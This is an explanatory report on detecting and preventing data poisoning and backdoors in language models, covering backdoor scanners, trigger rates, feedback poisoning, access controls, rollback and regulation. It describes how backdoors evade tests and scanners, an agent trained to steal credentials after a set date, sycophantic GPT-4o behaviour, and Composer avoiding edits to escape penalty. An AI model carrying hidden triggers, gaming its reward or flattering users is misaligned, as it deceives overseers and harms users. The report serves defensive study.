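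Finally, the scanner tests those ten candidates on 24 more questions and reports a backdoor if any candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to every question. For models that write code, Bullwinkel and colleagues instead used a program that finds security flaws, and reported a backdoor if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed code.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. Microsoft calls this fuzziness. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

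### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones.

| Models | Number tested | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trigger produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a method that needs so little information in advance, and it found more of the backdoors than two earlier scanners did. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The backdoored models were also less varied than their number suggests, since the team made 45 of them using only two planted behaviours.

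The scanner needs the model's weights, so an organisation can't use it on a model it reaches only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and recommends using it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied triggers with fixed wording, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from was more than 28 times the size of the largest model they studied.

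Triggers based on meaning may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. This casts doubt on the first step of Microsoft's scanner for triggers of this kind, although it was not a full test of the scanner, which tries many settings. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour, they could reconstruct such triggers for simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

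The scanner would probably fail on the insurer's claims model too. The model's trigger is the name of a repair shop, and the planted answer, "sound", is the correct answer for most claims, so a candidate trigger that makes the model answer "sound" 24 times in a row would hardly stand out. The insurer would have to write its own final test, using claims that the model should reject.

### Comparing models before release

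An organisation should test the finished model as well as the base model, because its own training may have added a backdoor or activated one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself activated the backdoor, so a base model could pass every test and misbehave only after the organisation had trained it.

One useful test is to give the same prompts to the base model, the last released version and the new version, and read the answers that differ. The team turns off random word choice so that nearly all the differences come from the models themselves. Comparing the new version with the base model shows the effects of all the organisation's training, most of them intended. Comparing it with the last release usually gives a shorter list of changes, which is easier to check for surprises.

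Averages can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose the insurer tests its April and May models on 2,000 old claims that investigators have already settled:

| | April model | May model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged correctly | 1,900 of 2,000 (95.0%) | 1,893 of 2,000 (94.7%) |
| Doubtful claims flagged | 270 of 300 | 263 of 300 |
| Doubtful claims from one repair shop flagged | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

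The overall fall could easily be normal variation between training runs, but the team should stop the release because of the result in the last row. The team can see that result only if it compares results shop by shop and the test set includes doubtful claims from that shop. The labels must also come from records that nobody with edit access to the training data can change. Otherwise, an attacker could make the May model's mistakes look correct.

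This comparison shows only what changed. If a backdoor in the base model survived fine-tuning, the base and custom models would give the same normal answers to every prompt without the trigger. Another developer's model might respond differently to the trigger, but the team would need a prompt that contains it to see the difference.

Ordinary tests rarely include such a prompt. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of realistic requests, the chance that a test with n prompts contains it is

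1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger phrase appears in one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. An attacker can also choose a string that no ordinary user would type. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. Even if a prompt contains the trigger, the team may miss the backdoor by running the prompt only once, because some backdoors don't activate every time.

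For agents, the trigger may not be in the user's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possibilities, including text on a web page, the name of a connected tool and details that build up over several messages. It concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't show how the model will behave inside another system. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to steal credentials began doing so when the computer's date reached a chosen year, and standard safety tests did not reveal it. A team can therefore test an agent in a copy of the real system, with fake credentials and several dates, though it can't try every condition.

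### Checks a small team can run

A team without researchers can deal with most of the danger from malicious files. Before it opens a downloaded model, it can:

- choose a SafeTensors version and delete any pickle files that come with it
- verify the publisher's signature or hash, and record the exact version
- compare the size of the files with the size expected for that model
- leave trust_remote_code off, or have a programmer read the scripts first
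- run at least two file scanners if it has to use a pickle file

Running two scanners helps because they miss different files. ModelAudit missed three of the 41 malicious uploads. All three were plain pickle files, and Fickling caught every malicious upload of that type. Together they would have found all 41, though with many false alarms. ModelAudit froze on the three files it missed, so a team should reject any file that a scanner can't finish checking. Fickling is free, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains how to add it to a team's existing checks. Security companies also sell scanners.

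If a model is available only as a pickle file, the team can open it on a computer that has no network connection, passwords or company data. The team can then save the weights as SafeTensors and move only the new file to the training server. This removes any malicious code in the pickle file, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

Small teams can also compare the old and new versions of a model before release. A script can send a few hundred prompts to both and list the answers that differ. Someone who knows the work, such as a claims investigator, can then judge those answers without understanding how the models were trained.

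Searching the weights for a backdoor takes more expertise. Microsoft's method requires no extra model training, but someone has to run the model on the organisation's own hardware, read its internal attention values and design a final test for the behaviour that would do the most harm. A team that can't do this can still reduce the risk by getting the base model directly from its developer instead of downloading a stranger's modified copy. It should repeat the file checks and comparisons each time it changes the base model.

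## Controlling access and monitoring training

Tests can miss a backdoor in a finished model, so it is safer to stop anyone planting one, or to notice the attempt before training ends. An organisation can control who writes to its own data, though not who writes to the web or to its base model's training data. It can also monitor its own data and training runs for unapproved changes.

### Who can change the data

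Most people who work on a model need to read its training data, but few need to change it. The insurer could let claims staff propose changes and require a second person to approve them. The approver should see the changed records as well as a description of the change, since "corrected some labels" could describe either an honest fix or an attack.

In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommend that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version, and that organisations record changes in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. If an employee relabels 25 claims, the old labels stay on record beside the new ones, with the employee's signature. Two employees could still conspire, and a busy approver might not check the changes closely.

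Changes to settings also need approval. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule, which determines where incoming data goes, can alter a training set without anyone touching the data sources or the training code. Labelling instructions and filter settings need the same protection. Even read access to the filters can help an attacker. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario in which spies steal engineers' passwords, study the company's filters, and then publish poisoned code that they know will pass.

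Programs need separate accounts too. The insurer's collection program should be able to add files but not overwrite old ones, and its training program should be able to read approved data but not edit it. Then a thief who steals the training program's key can't alter the claims. AI agents that prepare data also need separate accounts, and they should not be able to approve their own changes. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, alongside insiders and foreign states.

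Training machines should accept only approved software and signed datasets, and have no open connection to the internet. NSA advises stopping a training run and auditing the whole data store if the store's certificate fails the check before the run. The systems that build and install the training software also need protection, because they often hold keys to many other systems. Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package. Early in 2026, attackers compromised its build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys. A compromised build system can still give its output a valid signature.

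Finally, the organisation needs logs that can't be edited by the people whose actions they record. The training system can send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, and that is run by someone who doesn't administer the training machines. The log should record changes to data, permissions and settings, and the start of each training run. Under audit guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, auditors should also check that a company's policies cover automated model updates and retraining.

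Banerjee and Aarne consider access controls, protected logs and insider-threat programmes underdeveloped even at the companies that build the most advanced models. Organisations with smaller security teams are unlikely to have developed them further.

### The xAI key leak

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May 2025 that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had published a private key on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who found the key could query at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some of which appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

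GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked keys, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty programme, and the code disappeared from GitHub within hours.

Several ordinary controls could have prevented or shortened the leak. A secret scanner on the employee's computer could have blocked the upload. A key that expired after 30 days would have stopped working by 1 April, and a key limited to one project would have given access to far fewer models. The clearest failure was that GitGuardian's warning about the leak went only to the employee who had caused it. If the warning had also gone to the security team, xAI could have cancelled the key in March.

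In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported a second leak, in which an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency exposed a key that gave access to at least 52 xAI models. The code containing the key soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key still worked when the article was published.

Neither report mentions access to xAI's training data. A similar key with permission to write to a training set would let an outsider plant examples directly. Even a key that allows only queries could let an outsider plant examples if the organisation trains on logged conversations.

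### What a team can watch

Comparing each dataset version with the last one takes little effort and is especially good at exposing tampering by insiders. A script can list the added, removed and altered records and group them by source, label and account. The insurer might then see that one employee had changed 25 labels from "doubtful" to "sound", all for the same repair shop. Those changes would be easy to miss in an ungrouped list of 3,000 routine corrections. The comparison does not reveal records that were already false when they arrived.

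A sudden increase in records from one source can reveal an attacker who floods the data. But if a supplier normally sends about 1,000 repair estimates a month, 90 extra in one month might look like a busy month, and 10 extra a month for nine months would almost certainly go unnoticed. Record counts also won't reveal relabelling, which adds no records. The NSA suggests that gradual changes usually come from natural drift in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. This distinction is a weak guide to backdoors, because an attacker can add a few dozen examples slowly and the model's overall performance may never change.

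Disagreement between labellers can expose someone who labels falsely. Suppose two people independently label a random 10% of claims. If one labeller falsifies 25 claims, there is a 93% chance that a second person also labels at least one of them. But that produces only two or three disagreements on average, which the team could easily mistake for honest ones unless it notices that they all concern the same shop. The check fails if someone edits the labels afterwards, or changes the instructions so that every labeller makes the same mistake.

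A team can also record the loss on each training example, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the answer in the data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a method that tracks this loss throughout training and scores how unusual each example looks, using a few examples known to be clean. A false label may stand out because it contradicts what the model has learned from similar claims. Rare but genuine cases can stand out for the same reason, and planted examples that the model learns at a normal pace may not stand out. If the model reads each example only once, as in many large training runs, the team gets only one measurement per example. The average loss is even less informative, as the credential-theft experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues showed.

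Comparing each retrained model with earlier versions on a fixed set of tests detects changes only in behaviour that the tests cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's results on the fixed tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. None of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Nobody had attacked the model, but a behaviour planted by an attacker could pass the tests in the same way if they don't cover it.

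Monitoring the model in use can fill some of these gaps. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on the behaviour of its users and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team saw that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the scoring. A backdoor that only the attacker activates would hardly affect an average like this share.

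When something does change, the team has to find out why. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system whose answers get worse after three separate updates in two weeks. The team can trace the cause more easily if it has recorded which version of each component produced each answer.

### Planting harmless test examples

An organisation can measure how easily its own model learns a planted behaviour. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes a way to do this without knowing which attack to expect.

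Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method plants a task that is easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. For images, it covers 5% of the picture with an artificial pattern and gives every such picture the same label. The team trains a series of models with more and more of these pictures and finds the "resistance point", where the model has learned the task about half as well as it ever will. A stealthier or more complicated backdoor should need more examples, so the resistance point is a cautious estimate of how many a real one would need.

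They then searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that raised the resistance point without reducing accuracy much. The example counts in the table are their percentages multiplied by the size of each dataset.

| Task | Training examples | Planted examples needed, usual settings | Planted examples needed, resistant settings | Accuracy on the normal task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
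| Sorting small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 3 | 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| Recognising smiles (CelebA) | 162,770 | 50 | 197 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| Sorting photos into 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1,281,167 | 51 | 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2,490 | 10 | 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

More realistic backdoors needed more examples. On the small photos, an attack that changed a single pixel needed about 97 examples with the usual settings and 294 with the resistant ones.

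Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. Raising the resistance point for the small photos about ninefold lowered it by 15 percentage points. The resistant settings also made the model worse at recognising cats when the training data contained only a few cat pictures, because a model that ignores small groups of odd examples also ignores rare genuine ones. An insurer that used such settings might miss rare kinds of fraud.

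Measuring a resistance point required training 27 models, and searching for better settings required 360. At 8 to 10 minutes each, the 27 small-photo models would take about four hours to train on one GPU. For a model like Thomson, 27 final training runs at $450,000 each would cost about $12 million, so a company would have to test a smaller model or a short fine-tuning stage instead.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only classifiers, and it is less clear what the easiest backdoor would be for a language model. They also express resistance as a share of the data, but the number of examples is usually more useful for language models. Souly et al. and Lelle counted planted examples, but to study attacks rather than to audit a company's own training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made a similar count for comparison and found that a language model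 learned a simple trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples.

The insurer could run its own version in a few steps:

1. Invent a code that appears in no real claim, such as LARK-7731. Add it to copies of some sound claims and label them "doubtful".
2. Make copies of the training set that contain 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 of these claims.
3. Train at least three models on each copy with the normal settings, because results near the threshold can vary widely.
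4. Test each model on 200 other sound claims, with and without the code, and find the number of planted claims at which the code makes about half of them "doubtful".
5. Delete the test models and the altered copies.

If an attack needs 40 planted claims and a single clerk can add 500 without approval, the insurer has a good reason to tighten that limit. A limit of 39 wouldn't necessarily be safe, because a different attack might need fewer. The insurer could also send the planted claims through a copy of its normal approval process, without warning the reviewers, to see whether anyone notices them.

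### Feedback from users

Retraining on user feedback lets outsiders write to the training data continuously. The NSA says organisations should protect this feedback as carefully as any other training data.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only send prompts and rate answers thumbs up or down. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the false one whenever it appears. The experiments simulated this feedback and used models with 7 billion parameters. Before the attack, the main model chose false financial news over the correct answer in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so in 73%. In related experiments with 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

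The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of written solutions after only 200 malicious ratings. The attack was also weaker under a common alternative training method, where the model chose a false fact in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with up to 65% under the original method.

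An organisation should not rely on adding clean data to dilute poisoned data. The NSA suggests this when the amount of poisoned data is small, but the 10,000 ordinary ratings did not cancel out the 100 malicious ones. The organisation can use three other controls.

**Quarantine.** New feedback goes into a separate store that the training system can't read. After perhaps two weeks, the team removes ratings from accounts it has since blocked and trains a trial model on the rest. If the trial model passes the fixed tests, the team signs the batch and adds it to the training data.

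**Limits per user.** If an attack needs k ratings and each account can contribute at most m, the attacker needs at least k/m accounts. With a limit of five, 100 ratings would take 20 accounts. The limit has to cover all the feedback the organisation keeps, or one account could contribute five ratings in every round. The limit works better when accounts belong to paying customers than when anyone can open one for free.

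If 100 of 10,100 ratings are malicious, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 200 by hand has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer should read the whole conversation, because a request to flip a coin between two answers looks much stranger than the rating alone. Reading more from accounts that repeatedly rate answers on one subject also helps.

A long quarantine conflicts with rapid retraining. Jackson and colleagues want to train Composer on feedback about its current version, because older feedback is harder to train on and could push the model too far in one direction. They describe tests before each release and monitoring afterwards, but no quarantine or per-user limits.

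These controls also do little when honest users reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these ratings favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

### Removing a bad source and retraining

OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

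Restoring an old model gives a team time to build a clean new one. Suppose the insurer has used its lineage records to trace false claims to a supplier's March delivery, and has put its February model back into use. It should first close the route that the attacker used, for example by cancelling a stolen key. It should then remove the delivery from the dataset, along with anything derived from it, including rewritten copies of the claims, examples that the April and May models wrote, and users' ratings of those models' answers.

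Next, the insurer retrains from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the delivery. Continuing to train the May model would be risky, because clean training can take a very long time to remove a backdoor. The new model will not be identical to the one the insurer would have had without the attack, so hashes cannot confirm the repair. The insurer has to compare test results instead, and it now knows to include doubtful claims from the repair shop in the tests.

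| What the team kept | What it can do | What it must do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset versions, with the source of each record | Remove only the bad delivery | Rebuild the dataset from original records |
| The exact base model and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Start again from the same model | Download them again, if the developer still offers that version |
| Checkpoints from before the bad data | Repeat only the later training | Repeat all of its own training |
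| Settings, code and software versions | Repeat the training closely | Search for good settings again |
| Test results for earlier models | Check whether the new model is as good | Test the old models again, if it kept them |

Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a team has to record the training history during training. A team that uses an adapter must also keep the exact base model, since the adapter may behave unpredictably with any other version. If the bad data was used to train only the adapter, the team can discard it and train a new one on the same base model.

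Losing the dataset versions may cost more than losing the checkpoints, because the work before the final training run can cost far more than the run itself, as with Thomson.

If the insurer kept none of these, it has no safe model to return to. It should stop using the current model for claims decisions and send those claims to human investigators. It can then download a fresh copy of a base model, verify its signature and rebuild the dataset from the claims department's own records, without using the supplier. It should check the labels against the investigators' files, because those in the training copy may be wrong. Corrective training on the current model could reduce a known behaviour in the meantime, but in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment it left some of the backdoor in place.

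If the insurer doesn't know which source was bad, the rebuilt dataset could contain the same false claims. The insurer would then have to add the sources back one at a time, train a new model after each addition, and test it on doubtful claims from as many repair shops as possible.

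## What guidance asks for and what organisations report doing

Security agencies recommend most of the defences described so far, and EU law will require some of them from December 2027. It is hard to find out how many organisations use them, because the available surveys mostly cover what worries security staff and what has gone wrong, with little on whether organisations check their training data.

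### Guidance from security agencies

In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI data security, mainly for defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten general practices, which the table groups by the main threat each addresses.

| Practice | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record provenance | Tampering |
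| Check hashes in storage and transit | Tampering |
| Sign datasets and every revision | Tampering |
| Process data on trusted, isolated systems | Both |
| Classify data and control access | Both |
| Repeat risk assessments | Both |
| Encrypt data | Theft |
| Use certified storage devices | Theft |
| Mask or remove private details | Theft |
| Erase old drives securely | Theft |

An organisation could adopt all four practices against theft and remain almost as exposed to poisoning as before.

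The agencies also recommend measures against poisoning. An organisation should check outside data for malicious or inaccurate material before storing it, and sign the dataset when it arrives. It should look for outliers and filter the data before every training run, including fine-tuning. If it uses pages crawled from the web, it could trust an item, such as an image with its caption, only when the item appears on many sites. That makes an attack harder, but the automated tools that Graf and colleagues describe could post the same text on many sites.

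The agencies want organisations to consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their products are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, an honest supplier could sign it and still deliver poisoned data that it had not noticed. A certificate may be useful in a contract with a paid supplier, but a company that downloads an open-weight model usually has no such contract with the developer. When a model comes without assurances, the NSA can only advise caution.

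The agencies acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering, and call it a best-effort task. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. Organisations that build on open-weight language models will find this advice hard to follow completely, because those models have generally already been trained on crawled pages.

Another suggestion is to train several different models and use the majority's answer. Suppose the insurer splits its claims at random into three sets and trains a classifier on each. If an attacker has planted 25 false labels, each model learns from about eight of them. In Lelle's experiment, 25 planted examples were enough for a backdoor but 10 had almost no effect, so splitting the data might defeat the attack. An attacker who knew about the split could plant 75 instead. Each model would also have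 only a third of the data, and if all three started from the same base model, a backdoor in the base model could carry over to all three.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance in October 2025 that deals more with suppliers. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, supported it, and the centre updated it in March 2026. It advises organisations to:

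- keep outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it for malicious content and poisoning
- require an AI bill of materials, and find out which subcontractors are involved
- keep a register of the model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved
- choose file formats that cannot run code
- write security duties into contracts, and make sure suppliers report incidents
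- prepare a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain

Each risk comes with a question a buyer can ask a supplier, such as how the supplier makes sure nobody has tampered with its training data.

Some of its advice does not work well for trained models. The centre suggests that users rebuild a model from its components and build instructions, then compare the hash of their copy with the developer's. This can work for ordinary software, but repeating a large training run is expensive and rarely produces identical weights.

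A bill of materials lists the models that went into a system, but it doesn't alert anyone when a researcher later finds that one of them is unsafe. Neither set of guidance resolves this further limitation. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding machine-readable vulnerability records for models, like those that already exist for software. The records would have to carry over to fine-tuned versions of a model, so that a warning about the original also reached the users of every model built on it.

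Neither set of guidance specifies how many records to review, how many planted examples a filter should catch or which test result should stop a release. The agencies have good reason to leave this open, because datasets and risks differ widely. But a company can therefore truthfully say it follows the guidance while using a filter that would miss most attacks.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its three duties that matter most for training data apply to providers. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

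Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement also covers open-source models.

Under Article 10 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will also have to document where their training data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must look for biases and gaps, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding whether someone can get a loan among its examples of high-risk uses. A false label planted by an attacker is an error, but Article 10 is mainly about data quality and fairness.

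Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or the pre-trained components of a high-risk system. It therefore covers a poisoned base model as well as a poisoned claims file. It doesn't name a method or a level of protection, and the words "where appropriate" leave it unclear when measures are required.

The EU has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that companies and national authorities were not expected to be ready in time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

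| Duty | Whom it binds | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |
| Govern the quality and origin of training data | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices |
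| Protect against poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

Many custom models will never come under the Act's high-risk rules. In insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies as high-risk. The insurer's model flags doubtful repair claims, so it would probably not be covered, however much money depended on it.

### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

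A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not usually become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the company as a new provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is normally a third of 10²³ calculations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or a hundred times that for the most capable models.

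A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Reaching the lower limit would take about 70,000 times as much training.

Even a large project can stay well below a third. If a base model had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, a company that continued training the whole model would reach the limit at about 10 trillion. Thomson's initial 200 billion training tokens are 2% of that limit, although its reinforcement learning would add to the total. A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own modification, including the data it added.

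The rules for high-risk systems have no such threshold. If an employer fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand CVs, builds it into a sorting tool and uses the tool under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system. A company can also become the provider by substantially modifying someone else's high-risk system, or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In either case it takes on the duty to protect against poisoning, even though it may know very little about the base model's data.

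### What the Apertus summary reveals

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) shows what a company can learn from a training-data summary. It covers Apertus 1.5, which the institute released in July 2026, and follows a Commission template.

The summary gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens, but gives only broad ranges for images and audio. It names 18 large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, with their licences. The institute states that it used no user conversations and no private datasets from other companies. It also outlines its filters for personal data, toxic text and sites that had opted out, and links to a longer list of datasets and some of its code.

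This is useful to an organisation that builds on Apertus. If researchers later discovered that someone had poisoned one of the 18 datasets, the organisation could see at once that its base model might be affected. If it had built on a model whose data sources were private, it would have to ask the developer.

The summary is much less helpful for finding poison that nobody has discovered yet. It mentions no checks for poisoning, and the template has no question about them. It also gives no hashes, so a reader can't tell whether a dataset downloaded today matches the copy the institute used. One of the image datasets is a selection of 12 million images from LAION. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit LAION's image lists through expired web addresses, and the summary does not state whether anyone verified the selected images.

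The institute answered only "yes" when asked whether it used crawlers and whether it trained on AI-generated data. The summary does not identify the sites crawled, the models that generated the data or what those models wrote. A company would want to know about the models and their output, because a compromised model can pass on unwanted behaviour through the examples it writes.

The legally required summary doesn't mention the artificial poison that the developers planted in the first Apertus models' data. Someone who read only the summary wouldn't know to ask whether the new models have also learned from that text. Apertus is unusually open, so a reader who does know about the poison can look for the answer in its other documents.

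### What ISO 42001 auditors examine

Organisations can also pay an outside auditor to certify them under ISO 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023. It applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records it uses to control its AI work. The standard includes controls on how an organisation acquires and prepares data, judges the data's quality and records its provenance. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

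Auditors check that the procedures exist, that they meet the standard and that staff follow them. The standard does not require auditors to search the training data for planted examples or test the model for backdoors. If the insurer had a certificate, a customer could reasonably expect it to have a procedure for approving changes to claims data, but could not conclude from the certificate that 25 approved changes to one repair shop's claims were correct.

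IBM's ISO 42001 certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. The auditor, Schellman, finished in under three months and found nothing that failed to meet the standard. IBM's data store held more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, far more than any auditor could read in that time. The certificate is good evidence that IBM has orderly procedures, but only indirect evidence that the data is clean.

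### What practitioners have told researchers

Researchers have been asking practitioners about attacks on machine learning for several years, mostly in small studies. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, summarise several of them:

- Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations in a study from 2020. Most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.
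- Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of threats to security and privacy, because making the product work came first.
- Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that few had come across such attacks or the tools for studying them.
- Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies. Some practitioners thought the attacks important, while others did not know or worry about them. Many also confused them with ordinary security problems.

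Kakkad and colleagues then ran their own study, published in February 2026. It was a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals, although they sometimes refer to interviews. They recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for their university's alumni. Of the 24 people who replied, they chose 12 who worked in security or machine learning.

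Five of the 12 participants said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight with neural-network experience, five chose poisoning with large amounts of malicious data as the attack that best described the danger. About two-thirds of all participants thought security measures could affect a model's accuracy, which may help explain why teams hesitate to adopt them. Two recommended filtering training data before use, and another recommended encrypting it to prevent tampering.

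Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while the study found no clear link between a background in machine learning and such concern. This would matter if it is true more widely, because machine-learning engineers often prepare the training data. But the evidence is weak. With 12 participants, one or two different answers could change the result, and one of the two tests for machine-learning experience narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

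Kakkad and colleagues found no evidence that companies take proper precautions against these attacks, but this does not show that companies fail to take them. The published results do not include how many participants' employers compare hashes before training, require approval for label changes or scan downloaded models. Some answers may also be several years old, given when recruitment began.

### Have a quarter of organisations suffered poisoning?

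A much larger survey seems to show that poisoning is common. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security professionals said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. The research company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and 1,001 in the US in July and August 2025.

The software company IO, formerly ISMS.online, commissioned the survey. It sells a product that helps companies comply with security standards, including ISO 42001. In its press release, IO (2025) announced that one in four organisations had suffered data poisoning, and its chief executive recommended ISO 42001 as part of the answer. The figure may be correct, but it needs checking because IO has a commercial interest in it.

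Respondents to the survey selected the types of security incident their business had experienced from a list that included data poisoning. The published question includes no definition of poisoning, so some respondents may have counted a failed attempt, a chatbot that repeated false information from a website, or ordinary bad data. This is more likely given that Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners confuse attacks on models with other security problems.

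Poisoning is hard to detect, so it is also unclear how so many respondents could have known it had happened. The report has no information on how respondents discovered the incidents or whether anyone confirmed them. 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, but the research on filters and scanners does not support that level of confidence.

Other answers from the same survey make the figure look even less likely. Respondents reported poisoning more often than ransomware (19%) and almost as often as phishing (30%), even though ransomware attackers usually reveal the attack by demanding money and phishing targets almost every company.

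Many of the businesses probably had no training data to poison. In the Linux Foundation's survey, more than half of organisations trained no models. If the same were true of these businesses, more than half of those that trained models would have had to suffer poisoning within a single year. Respondents might also have counted attacks on AI products they had bought, but they would have been even less likely to detect those.

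The survey's question about fines is a useful test because the answers can be partly checked against public records. Muncaster reports that 71% of respondents, or about 2,130 people, said their business had been fined in the previous 12 months for a data breach or for violating data protection rules. For all of those answers to be true, more than 1,100 of the 2,000 British respondents must have worked for a business that had been fined, even if all 1,001 American respondents did too.

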